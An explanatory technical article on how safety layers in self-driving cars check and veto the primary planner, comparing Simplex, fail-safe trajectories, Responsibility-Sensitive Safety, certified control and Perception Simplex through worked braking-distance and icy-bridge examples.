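# How a safety layer overrules a self-driving car: unidentified obstacles, icy roads and the cost of false alarms

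## What a safety veto is and when a vehicle needs one

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes instead of a person. The primary planner is the part of the software that picks the route and the exact path along it, balancing travel time, comfort and risk. Many designs add a safety layer, a separate function that checks the primary planner's choice and can reject it, which is called a veto. The override is what the vehicle does instead, such as slowing, braking, steering away or taking another road.

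Aircraft used this idea before cars did. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex flight controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. The simpler controller keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn in 2016. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

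A vehicle needs such a layer when nobody can show in advance that its planner always chooses safe actions. This is hard to show by road testing alone. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that cars would have to drive 275 million miles to establish, with 95% confidence, a fatality rate below that of human drivers, and they add that every change to the code undermines the evidence already gathered. Software made up of large neural networks is also hard to inspect. Srikanth Thirumalai, head of onboard software at the robotaxi company Waymo, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate, meaning they produce output with no basis in their input.

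### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h on an unlit road at night, and something low and dark lies in its lane 40 metres ahead.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar (laser ranging) captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene, cameras capture meaningful details such as the text of a sign or the colour of a traffic light, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. At night, the camera image of a dark object may be poor while the lidar still returns a cluster of points above the road surface.

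Detection software uses those points to determine that something is there. Classification then tries to match it to a known class, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian. Here no class fits, so it becomes an unclassified object, which could be a plastic bag, a strip of lorry tyre or a person who has fallen. Tracking links the detections over time to give the object's position and speed. Prediction estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. The missing class causes the most trouble at this step, because a person may get up and move but a strip of tyre will not.

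The next stage is planning, for which *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) describes a widely used pipeline of three modules. Route planning finds a path from start to destination, using mature search methods that are already on sale. Behaviour planning chooses manoeuvres such as following, yielding or changing lane. Trajectory planning calculates the short stretch of motion that carries out the manoeuvre. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) explains that a control loop then compares the actual speed and steering angle with the planned ones and keeps correcting the difference. For the car at night, this means braking more or less.

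Newer systems merge some of these steps. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model in which one part fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects, and another predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard layer then verifies those trajectories. According to the company's 2026 post, this layer checks every trajectory against physical limits and traffic law.

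### How a planner arrives at a hazardous choice

A planner compares options by giving each one a cost and taking the cheapest. *Design Space of Behaviour Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) lists safety, comfort, progress and energy efficiency as the requirements that a trajectory has to meet. Actual cost functions combine such terms in various ways: Müller and Buchholz (2019), in *A Risk and Comfort Optimizing Motion Planning Scheme for Merging Scenarios*, minimise the risk of breaking a safety constraint together with jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A simple version for a whole trip is

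J = T + C + λp

where T is travel time in minutes, C is discomfort converted into minutes, p is the probability of a serious crash on the trip, and λ is the delay in minutes that the designer would accept to prevent one certain crash.

A car has two routes to its destination on a winter morning. The shorter one takes 10 minutes and crosses a bridge that may be icy. The longer one takes 16 minutes, has more bends, and runs over treated roads. Discomfort counts as 1 minute on the bridge route and 2 on the detour. The chance of a crash is one in a million on either route in good conditions, and one in 20,000 on the bridge route when the bridge is icy. These figures are invented, but they show where the choice goes wrong. In every row of the table, the bridge really is icy.

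| What the planner works with | Cost by the bridge | Cost by the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data show the ice; λ = 1,000,000 | 61 | 19 | Detour |
| Data show a dry bridge; λ = 1,000,000 | 12 | 19 | Bridge |
| Data show the ice; λ = 10,000 | 11.5 | 18 | Bridge |
| No risk term at all | 11 | 18 | Bridge |

The planner optimises correctly in all four rows. With the larger λ, it avoids the bridge once the chance of a crash there exceeds about one in 125,000. With the smaller λ, it keeps using the bridge until the chance reaches about one in 1,400, and the software would detect no fault.

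Badly chosen weights turn up in published work. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined reward functions from research on reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error to maximise a score. A reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed. For nine of them, the team could calculate the scores of two trips: one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash the higher score. The team then worked out how often a car could crash before each function would score staying parked higher than driving. For all nine, that crash rate was at least as high as the team's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

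These were research projects, one of them set in a racing video game, so we can infer little from them about the planners in commercial vehicles. They do show how easy it is to make the error. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their reward functions by hand until the learned driving looked satisfactory. A planner also doesn't account for anything its reward function leaves out.

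One argument for lenient weights is that a heavy penalty for crashes can teach a learning system never to move. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. They also point out that people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather, so the cost function has to leave staying parked as a possible choice.

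### What a separate check catches

In the scheme Hobbs and colleagues describe, a performance-driven controller proposes an input, and the safety layer lets it through unchanged unless it would break a safety constraint. If it would, the layer substitutes the closest safe input it can find. The safety layer therefore need not weigh travel time against crash risk, and its constraint stays the same however the designers tune the controller.

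On the winter morning, a rule that closes any bridge with reported ice would correct the planner whose λ is too small and the one with no risk term. It would not help the planner whose data show a dry bridge if the safety layer reads the same data. Jackson and colleagues see this reliance on shared data as the main weakness of the classic arrangement in cars. The backup controller duplicates the control software, but both controllers depend on one perception system, and in a car perception is more error-prone than control.

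In its 2025 post, Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but also says that the model component that generates trajectories produces signals for validating them. An object missing from that model's output could therefore be missing from part of the check too.

Giving the safety layer its own sensors helps, but how much is disputed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues that camera and lidar fail differently even when bad weather affects both, since the camera may miss an object while the lidar may report one that is only a reflection from particles in the air. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports preliminary results indicating that designers cannot assume neural networks make independent errors, even when the networks work from different data. However, its experiments did not cover sensors as physically different as camera,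 lidar and radar. Some faults also corrupt the data before the software combines the sensors, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a frozen image frame. The central decision in choosing a safety layer's architecture is how much it should share with the planner.

### Vetoes on actions, speeds and routes

A veto on an action rejects a single manoeuvre or trajectory, and must come within about a second. In the night-time example, the safety layer brakes when the car is about to continue towards the object at 50 km/h. Many ordinary cars already have a limited form of this, automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes when it predicts an imminent collision. Jackson and colleagues consider AEB useful but insufficient, because it may brake too late to prevent the collision.

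A speed veto limits how fast the car may travel for seconds or minutes, without changing its path. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), since amended, sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles. It lists a temporary cut in maximum speed as one possible response to road surface or weather.

A route veto closes a road or an area for minutes or hours. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a monitor with this wider scope. It predicts the effects of a command several steps ahead and rejects the command if the vehicle would become unsafe or could no longer complete its mission. Its checks include restricted regions. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle on the road ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so a collision check alone would allow the car to continue, but the car should turn round or take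 another route.

The European regulation makes nearly the same divisions. It separates operational functions, which work over milliseconds, from tactical functions such as lane choice, which work over seconds. Choosing destinations and waypoints is strategic, and the regulation leaves strategic functions out of its definition of the driving task. A car can therefore perform the whole legally defined task correctly on a road it should never have taken. Once a car is on the icy bridge, it has little grip for braking, so the useful time for a veto was several junctions earlier.

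A vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself. The regulation's definition covers weather and other environmental limits, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular traffic or road features. If a vehicle's ODD excludes ice, no setting of λ makes it acceptable for the vehicle to drive itself across an icy bridge.

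When a trip cannot go on, the vehicle tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, lists mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and departure from the ODD among the reasons for ending a trip this way. Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the vehicle may stop in its lane or on the shoulder, leave the highway, or drive to the nearest parking spot. Most vetoes don't require this, and a car that slows down or takes a detour continues its trip. The United Nations has also drafted a regulation on automated driving, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

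### Four possible outcomes

Every decision of the safety layer, including the decision to do nothing, ends in one of four ways.

| Outcome | Unidentified object at night | Bridge that may be icy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct veto | A person is lying in the lane; the car stops in time | The bridge is icy; the car takes the detour |
| False alarm | The object is a plastic bag; the car brakes hard for it | The bridge is dry; the car takes the detour and loses six minutes |
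| Missed hazard | A person is lying in the lane; the car brakes too late or not at all | The bridge is icy; the car crosses at normal speed and slides into the barrier |
| Correct silence | The object is a plastic bag; the car drives on | The bridge is dry; the car crosses it |

Whether a veto was correct depends on what the planned action would have led to, not on how the software labelled the object. A sensor error is therefore different from a veto error. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) defines a false positive as a sensor reporting an object that is absent, and a false negative as a sensor reporting nothing when an object is present. It holds that such errors matter only where they could affect safety. For example, a phantom object two lanes away may never cause a veto.

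The same work treats false negatives as the main safety concern. It says false positives make the ride uncomfortable but will not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. Drivers often follow too closely, so that condition is hard to rely on. Jackson and colleagues call emergency braking on an empty highway clearly unacceptable.

A monitor should be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. To be verifiable, it must be small and simple enough for engineers to prove it correct or test it exhaustively. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the planned action is a safety risk, and a sensitive one protects the vehicle across a wide range of conditions. A monitor could be perfectly tolerant by never intervening, or perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, but achieving both is hard. In falling snow, for example, a lidar monitor that counts snowflakes as obstacles will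 stop the car on a clear road, but one with a crude snow filter may delete a real obstacle along with the flakes. A more sophisticated filter could reduce both errors, but would probably make the monitor too complex to verify. The right alarm threshold depends on how likely each error is and how serious its consequences are.

### The distance needed to stop

A veto can prevent a collision with an object in the lane only while it is still physically possible to avoid the object. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but it is already unsafe because it can no longer stop in time.

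Tyre grip determines how soon that point comes. The friction coefficient, written μ, is the ratio of the greatest force the tyres can exert along the road to the weight pressing them onto it. On a level road the greatest possible deceleration is therefore about μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A car moving at speed v covers a distance vt during the delay t before the brakes act. It then needs v²/(2μg) to come to rest, because the friction force acting over that distance has to absorb all of the car's kinetic energy. The total is

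d = vt + v²/(2μg)

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a dry road with μ = 0.7 and a delay of 0.5 s, the reaction distance is 7 m and the braking distance is 14 m, for a total of about 21 m. The braking distance doesn't depend on the car's mass, but it quadruples when the speed doubles.

The car at night detected its object at 40 m. It can travel another 19 m, or about 1.4 seconds, before it has to commit to braking. The safety layer can use that time to gather more sensor data and try to tell a bag from a person. A later veto counts as a missed hazard, even if the car is braking hard when it reaches the object. If μ were half as large, the braking distance would double to 28 m, and the time left to decide would shrink to about a third of a second.

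## Choosing the architecture: who checks the planner, and with what information

Engineers can divide the work between the primary planner and the safety layer in several ways. The designs differ in what the layer checks, where it gets its information about the road, what the car does after a veto, and which assumptions the safety guarantee depends on. The assumptions deserve the closest scrutiny, because most of these designs come with a mathematical proof that applies only when its assumptions are true.

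### Simplex: handing over to a simpler controller

Most of the designs descend from Simplex, an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, two controllers run in parallel. One aims at performance and may contain neural networks, while the other, the trusted controller, uses conservative methods that engineers can verify. The designers define a safe region, which contains the states that meet the system's limits and involve no collision. Within it they define a smaller recovery region, from which the trusted controller can always keep the vehicle safe. The trusted controller takes over when the vehicle's state reaches the edge of the recovery region.

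In the night-time example, the car is moving at 50 km/h towards a fixed object on a dry road. The safe region extends up to the object, but the recovery region ends about 21 m short of it, because the car needs that distance to stop. The software also runs its checks in cycles. If the next check comes 0.1 s later, the car will have moved another 1.4 m, so the switch has to happen at least 22.4 m from the object.

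Simplex therefore checks the vehicle's state against a boundary engineers worked out in advance. It normally relies on the same perception as the planner, so its guarantee assumes that the reported positions of obstacles are right. The guarantee also assumes an accurate model of the vehicle and a correct trusted controller. The boundary is easy to find for one car and one fixed object. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) say in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct way to construct the trusted controller and its switching rule for systems with non-linear equations of motion.

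Their alternative does the proof while the vehicle is driving instead of during design. In each cycle, the planner proposes a command. A backup controller builds a sequence that starts with this command and ends in a maneuver that stays safe indefinitely, such as pulling over and stopping. A decision module then simulates the sequence or, if disturbances matter, calculates every state it could lead to. If the sequence passes, the vehicle carries out the first command and stores the rest. If it fails, or the calculation takes too long, the vehicle follows the sequence it stored earlier.

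Neither controller has to be trustworthy. The vehicle starts with a safe sequence and replaces it only with another that has passed the check, so it always has a safe sequence to follow. However, the proof holds only if the decision module is correct and the model of the vehicle is accurate.

This proof would also hold for a module that rejected every new sequence, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second theorem with three conditions under which the planner keeps full control. The planner must propose only commands from which a safe continuation exists, the backup controller must find a safe continuation whenever there is one, and the decision module must accept every safe sequence. Real backup controllers will sometimes miss a safe continuation. Each miss causes a false alarm, so a poor backup controller makes the vehicle hesitate more often but does not make it dangerous. The paper's case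 studies involve groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, so they show little about how often such false alarms would occur in traffic.

### Fail-safe trajectories: no plan without an escape

Pek and Althoff apply a similar rule to cars in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. Their safety layer lets the car follow a plan only while the car has a verified escape maneuver.

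The planner first produces a comfortable intended trajectory that avoids the most likely movements of other road users. The safety layer then calculates every place those road users could legally reach over the next few seconds. It uses these areas to find the last moment at which the car could still safely leave the intended trajectory, which Pek and Althoff call the time-to-react. The layer keeps the plan up to that moment and attaches an emergency manoeuvre that ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. Rejecting every plan that touches the reachable areas would cause constant false alarms, because the areas grow quickly with time.

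The car may follow the combined trajectory once the layer has verified both parts. While the car drives the first part, the planner and the layer prepare the next pair. If the layer cannot verify a new pair, the car continues with the old one and carries out its emergency manoeuvre. The layer tries braking first and considers swerving only if braking is not enough.

The team ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they gave it a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. After seven seconds, the emergency manoeuvre took over and stopped the BMW just in front of it. In another experiment, a vehicle that existed only in the car's software cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. A third used a foam pedestrian with simulated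 movement. The experiments are good evidence that the car can carry out its emergency manoeuvres, but weak evidence of how well it perceives real traffic.

To find out how often the layer would intervene, Pek and Althoff recorded four drives on a 17 km route near Munich in afternoon commuter traffic. A person drove, and the team later ran the layer on the recordings, treating the driver's control inputs as the intended plan. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. The team examined each failure by hand.

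| Reason for the failed check | Number | Pek and Althoff's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Highly uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | Justified |
| Layer lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | Unjustified |
| Optimisation software found no escape although one existed | 14 | Unjustified |
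| Another vehicle drove off the edge of the map | 7 | Unjustified |

Unjustified failures made up 0.9% of all checks but more than half of the vetoes. If this drive took the average time of 23 minutes, they would have affected about 12 seconds of it. The longest lasted 1.75 s and would have slowed the car by 30%, which Pek and Althoff think passengers would not immediately notice. Missing traffic rules, software faults and a vehicle leaving the mapped area caused these failures, and engineers can probably fix many of these problems. However, a veto counted as justified if the driver broke a distance rule or the data were poor, even if no crash was about to happen. Some of the 47 justified vetoes may therefore also have been false alarms that stopped a safe action.

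A recording also cannot show how traffic would have responded to an override. *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (Pek, 2020) reports user studies with an adaptive cruise control system in which passengers felt safer and more comfortable with the layer, but that feeling does not show that the layer reduces collisions.

The guarantee depends on two large assumptions. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it enters the sensors' field of view, so the check also omits any object that perception misses. They also promise safety only if other road users behave legally. Their prediction method can adjust when a particular road user breaks the rules, but their central claim is that the car will never cause an accident, and other road users still may.

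### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a rule for the gap

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance technology, took a simpler approach in their 2017 paper on a formal model of self-driving cars. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns common-sense rules of the road into formulas. The best known gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction:

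d = max{0, vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)}

The symbols are:

- d, the minimum gap in metres
- vᵣ and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars
- ρ, the response time of the rear car in seconds
- a, the greatest acceleration the rear car may have during the response time
- b, the braking deceleration that the rear car will at least achieve afterwards
- B, the hardest braking deceleration expected of the front car

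The formula describes a bad case in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until its response time ends and then brakes less hard. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car travels. If the gap is at least the difference between these distances, the cars do not touch.

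Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) on a dry road. Let ρ be 0.5 s, a be 2 m/s² and b be 5 m/s². For B, take 6.9 m/s², which is roughly what a friction coefficient of 0.7 allows. The rear car covers 6.95 + 0.25 m during its response time, by which point it is moving at 14.9 m/s. It then needs 22.2 m to stop. The front car needs 14.0 m. The minimum gap is therefore

6.95 + 0.25 + 22.2 − 14.0 = 15.4 m

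or about 1.1 seconds of driving.

The required gap depends heavily on how hard the designer expects each car to brake. If the designer counts on only 4 m/s² from the rear car, the gap grows to 21 m. If the rear car can match the front car's 6.9 m/s², 9 m is enough. For a stationary obstacle, v_f is zero, and the car needs 29 m with the original settings, or 21 m if it brakes at the limit of grip and does not accelerate first. The original settings, with their cautious value for b, therefore trigger the veto 8 m earlier, which makes the car more likely to brake for something harmless. On ice, the designer has to lower the braking values.

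RSS checks gaps beside the car as well as ahead of it. When a gap becomes unsafe, the car has to respond within the response time ρ and brake with a deceleration of at least b. If every road user followed the rules, there would be no collisions.

Pek and Althoff object that real road users may not follow such common-sense rules, and that RSS lacks a formal specification that a car could use to verify its trajectories while driving. The first objection applies partly to their own method, which also assumes that road users obey the law, although it covers every legal movement instead of a set of standard responses. In the case they use, their safe-distance formula is the same as the RSS one without the acceleration during the response time.

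Jackson and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that the perception software RSS relies on is too complex to verify. RSS uses the car's full perception system to locate vehicles and pedestrians so that it can intervene at the right times. Its formula takes the gap as an input, so it cannot detect when the gap is wrong.

### Certified control: making the planner supply the evidence

Jackson and colleagues considered giving the safety layer a simple perception system of its own, but concluded that perception good enough to avoid both false alarms and missed hazards would be too complex to verify.

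Their main example is lidar in snow. A very simple monitor could measure the share of laser beams crossing the lane ahead that return from closer than the stopping distance, and brake if that share exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a motorcycle blocks 8% of the beams and falling snow reflects 15% of the beams that reach it. With both present, about 22% return early.

| Scene | Early returns | Threshold 5% | Threshold 18% | Threshold 25% |
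|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air, motorcycle ahead | 8% | Brakes | Missed hazard | Missed hazard |
| Snow, empty lane | 15% | False alarm | Drives on | Drives on |
| Snow, motorcycle ahead | 22% | Brakes | Brakes | Missed hazard |

No fixed threshold works for all three scenes, because the monitor would have to brake at 8% in one scene and not at 15% in another. The threshold could rise with the snowfall, but then the monitor would have to measure it. The monitor could instead check how the points are arranged, since snowflakes are scattered and a motorcycle's points lie close together, but that would be a filter, which adds the complexity the designers wanted to avoid.

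In certified control, the planner's side filters the sensor readings and the monitor checks the result. The main software submits a certificate containing the proposed action and selected sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. The sensor units sign their readings cryptographically, so the main software can choose among them but cannot invent any.

For the car to continue ahead in snow, the main software removes the points it takes for snowflakes and submits the rest to the monitor. Each remaining point is physical evidence that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that no point is closer than the stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane's cross-section, and that the spaces between neighbouring points do not exceed a set maximum. If all three conditions hold, no obstacle both wider and taller than the permitted spaces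 can be within the stopping distance.

The check on spacing catches the filter's mistakes. If the main software deletes a fallen branch as though it were snow, it leaves a hole in the points, and the monitor rejects the certificate. Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using falling confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. With suitable filter settings, the monitor accepted certificates through the confetti when the way was clear. When they altered the main software to delete the cables, the monitor rejected the certificates.

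The monitor had 32 lines of code, and the team proved it correct by hand. The software that prepared the certificate had 2,162 lines. This is the paper's best evidence that checking is much easier than finding, but the comparison overstates the difference, because 2,064 of those lines come from general-purpose libraries and the team wrote only 98. The paper also cites seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines, which took engineers 25 to 30 person-years to verify. A basic snow filter needs far fewer lines than that. The argument that a monitor cannot be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive all at once is therefore weaker for lidar than for cameras, whose images generally need neural networks to interpret.

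Certified control can also cause false alarms. A bug in the main software can produce a bad certificate for a safe action, and the monitor will then stop the car. A whiteout would also cause a false alarm, because too few points would remain to fill the lane. The monitor checks only the size and shape of a hole, so it cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock, and it can miss a tall, very thin object that fits between the points. Its guarantee assumes that the sensors, brakes and steering work. A planner that consists of one large neural network from sensors to steering may have no explicit reasoning from which to build a certificate.

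### A detector simple enough to analyse

In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built the kind of monitor that Jackson and colleagues had judged unworkable. Their safety layer has its own obstacle detector, which uses lidar and geometry without a neural network. They kept the detector simple by limiting its task to what is needed to avoid a collision, which is detecting an obstacle and measuring its distance without identifying it.

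The detector compares the heights of neighbouring lidar points. Points on flat road form a shallow slope, and a sudden change of angle marks an obstacle. Because the method is geometric, the team could calculate the smallest obstacle height at which detection is certain. That height increases roughly linearly with distance. The safety layer compares its own list of obstacles with the planner's and applies the emergency brake if the planner has missed one that the car could hit within its stopping time.

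The guarantee comes with a speed limit. If the detector can be sure of finding an obstacle of the required height only within a certain range, the car must be able to stop within that range. For a usable stopping distance D, a processing delay L and a deceleration b, the highest safe speed is

v = √((bL)² + 2bD) − bL

This is the stopping-distance equation solved for speed. In the team's simulation, with b = 7.5 m/s² and an obstacle 0.75 m high, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h). That corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m in clear air. The equation should use the distance at which detection is certain, which can be much shorter than the range on the sensor's data sheet.

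Bansal and colleagues checked the detector on 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, taken from 16 clear-weather scenes in Waymo's public dataset. Automatic scoring found 163 possible misses. The team inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the detector had split into several boxes, which left no true misses. Even if every obstacle were an independent trial, zero misses in 7,565 would only show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1 in 2,500. Many of the labels come from consecutive views of the same objects, so the evidence is weaker than that.

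In simulation, the team then hid a stationary vehicle from the planner's object list. At speeds below the limit, the results matched those of a car that had braked from the start. Above the limit, there were more collisions than in that ideal case.

This design shows that a monitor can have verifiable perception of its own, contrary to the strongest reading of Jackson's argument. The design is also sensitive within its limits, but it does not show that such a monitor is tolerant. The mathematical model leaves out the parts of the detector that reduce false positives. In a later paper, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the design's lead author and other colleagues concede that it can perform much worse than the planner alone, even when the planner has made no mistake. They attribute this to the design's caution and to its only override, a full stop.

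The analysis also assumes that each laser beam returns from the first solid surface it meets, which fails in dust, smoke, fog or rain, and would also fail in snow. As a rule of thumb, the 2022 paper suggests that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. For the simulated car, that would lower the safe speed to about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog, even with dry-road braking. A car that enforced those limits would be safe from the stationary obstacles the theorem covers, but it would be of little use on many roads. Jackson's argument therefore still applies in difficult weather, where a simple detector must either stop the car too often or give up its guarantee.

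### Shared or independent perception

The designs compare as follows.

| Design | Information for the check | After a rejection | When the guarantee fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Usually the planner's perception | Trusted controller takes over | Perception or the vehicle model is wrong |
| Fail-safe trajectories | The car's shared model of its surroundings | Car follows its last verified escape | An obstacle is undetected, or someone breaks traffic law |
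| RSS | The car's full perception | Car brakes or restores the gap | A measured gap or an assumed braking rate is wrong |
| Certified control | Signed readings chosen by the planner's side | Monitor blocks the action or substitutes a safer one | Sensors fail, or the obstacle fits between readings |
| Perception Simplex | Its own simple lidar detector | Car makes an emergency stop | Obstacle is too low, speed too high or air too murky |

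Past crashes suggest that the safety check should be at least partly independent of the system it checks. Bansal and colleagues reviewed four fatal crashes involving vehicles under some form of automated control, all with public investigation reports. In three, the system did not detect a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored her. A check that used the same list of objects as the planner would probably have approved the plan each time.

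Cheng, Gulati and Yan (2019), in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems*, use the term "diverse redundancy" for different methods that each cover the whole chain from sensing to steering and braking. A second copy of the same software does not count because both copies would make the same mistake.

A safety layer with its own detector prevents far fewer misses if that detector fails for the same reasons as the planner's perception. Suppose the planner's perception misses one hazard in 10,000 and the layer's simpler detector misses one in 100. If the layer used the planner's perception, the car would still miss one in 10,000. If the two detectors' errors were independent, it would miss one in a million. But suppose a tenth of the planner's misses have a cause that also makes the layer miss the hazard, such as spray on both sensors. The car would then miss about one in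 92,000, roughly eleven times as many as with independent errors. Improving the layer's detector would barely help, because the shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of the remaining misses.

The drawback of independent perception is that the layer's detector makes false detections that the planner's does not. With shared perception, the planner and the layer at least use the same detections. The near-field lidar brake monitor described in the next section limits false detections by checking only a small area.

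*Synergistic Simplex* proposes a compromise in which the safety layer may use some of the planner's information. Safety standards prohibit this for unverified machine learning, according to the paper, because a fault could spread into the safety layer. The researchers trace how faults can spread between software functions, and distinguish functions that feed the planner's obstacle detector, functions that use the detector's output, and functions with no connection to it, such as lane detection. Using the lane's position, the safety layer could ignore a parked car at the roadside that it might otherwise brake for.

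The team classes lane and obstacle detection as independent, although both use the same sensor inputs. That is reasonable for software faults, but a frozen camera image could still corrupt both. If the lane estimate were wrong, the layer might also ignore an object that really was in the car's path. A cautious designer would use lane information to trim only the edges of the area the layer checks, and would have the layer check directly ahead regardless of the lane estimate.

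On this evidence, a car needs both kinds of check. A check based on fail-safe trajectories or RSS can use detailed, shared perception to assess gaps and the movements of other road users, with few unnecessary interventions. A small independent detector can look for solid objects that the shared perception has missed. No study described here tests this combination on public roads.

### Giving control back to the planner

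The simplest rule for resuming normal driving after a veto is to return control to the planner as soon as it proposes a plan that passes the check. Black-box Simplex works this way, and a car on a fail-safe trajectory can likewise resume comfortable driving once the layer has verified a new plan. Perception Simplex is stricter and abandons the trip until the fault in the planner's perception has cleared.

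An immediate return can cause rapid switching. Suppose the RSS limit at 50 km/h is 15.4 m and the planner is set to keep a gap of 14 m. The layer brakes at 15.4 m and hands back control at 15.5 m. The planner then closes the gap again at, say, 1 m/s, and the next veto comes a tenth of a second later. The proofs for black-box Simplex still hold, because they don't limit how often control may switch, but the passengers and the driver behind would experience repeated, abrupt braking.

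Engineers commonly prevent this with hysteresis, using one threshold to start an intervention and another to end it. If the layer brakes at 15.4 m but returns control only at 20 m, the planner needs nearly five seconds at the same closing speed to trigger another veto. The layer can also require that the road stay clear for a set time, so that the brakes stay on if an object vanishes from a single lidar scan. Both measures also make each false alarm last longer.

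A better remedy, used in *Synergistic Simplex*, is for the layer to send the planner the constraint that its plan broke and request a new plan. If the new plan passes, the car follows it. Otherwise the layer uses its own safe action. In the example, the planner would receive 15.4 m as a minimum and could settle at 17 m, which would remove the cause of the switching. This only works if the planner can produce a new plan before the last moment for braking. The night-time car had 1.4 seconds to spare on a dry road, but only about a third of a second with half the grip.

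Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that avoid an abrupt handover by smoothly adjusting the planner's command instead of replacing it. Such a filter might reduce the car's acceleration slightly at 18 m and more at 16 m. This works well when a gap closes gradually, but helps little when an object first appears at the stopping distance.

### What the companies disclose

Waymo's onboard validation layer, as the company describes it, most closely resembles RSS and fail-safe trajectories. The signals it receives from the model that generates the trajectories are loosely like a certificate, but this would matter only if the layer tested them against sensor data that the model could not alter. Waymo's claim that the layer is independent remains unverified. To check it, an outsider would need to know whether the layer does this test, whether it has its own obstacle detector, and what the car does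 when a trajectory fails validation.

Mobileye's researchers wrote the RSS paper, and Nvidia published a comparable method, the Safety Force Field, in 2019. But it remains unverified whether either company's current production systems apply these rules in a separate layer, with separate perception, or as one more term in the planner.

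## Responding to an object the vehicle cannot identify

Before a safety layer brakes for an object ahead, it must determine that the planned path leads to a collision. This requires the object's position, size and motion, but not its identity.

The car is again on the unlit road, doing 50 km/h (13.9 m/s). This time the lidar detects an object 0.5 m wide, 40 m ahead and 3 m to the left of the car's centreline. Over several scans, the object moves to the right at 1 m/s. The car will cover the 40 m in 2.9 s, and by then the object will be 0.1 m from the centreline. A car 2 m wide hits any object of that width whose centre is within 1.25 m of the centreline, so the two will collide unless one of them changes speed or direction. The calculation is the same for a pedestrian, a dog or a rolling tyre.

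Knowing an object's class still improves the decision, because it narrows the prediction of how the object will move and indicates how much harm a collision would do. It also helps show whether the car can drive over the object, as it can with a flattened cardboard box but not with a concrete block.

Much of this information helps the car decide that it does not need to brake. A sensible rule for the safety layer is therefore to treat an object in the path as an obstacle until there is good evidence that it is harmless, and a missing or unstable label is not good evidence. The safety layer should also require stronger support for a label that would cancel a veto than for one that would confirm it, because hitting a person is far worse than stopping for a bag.

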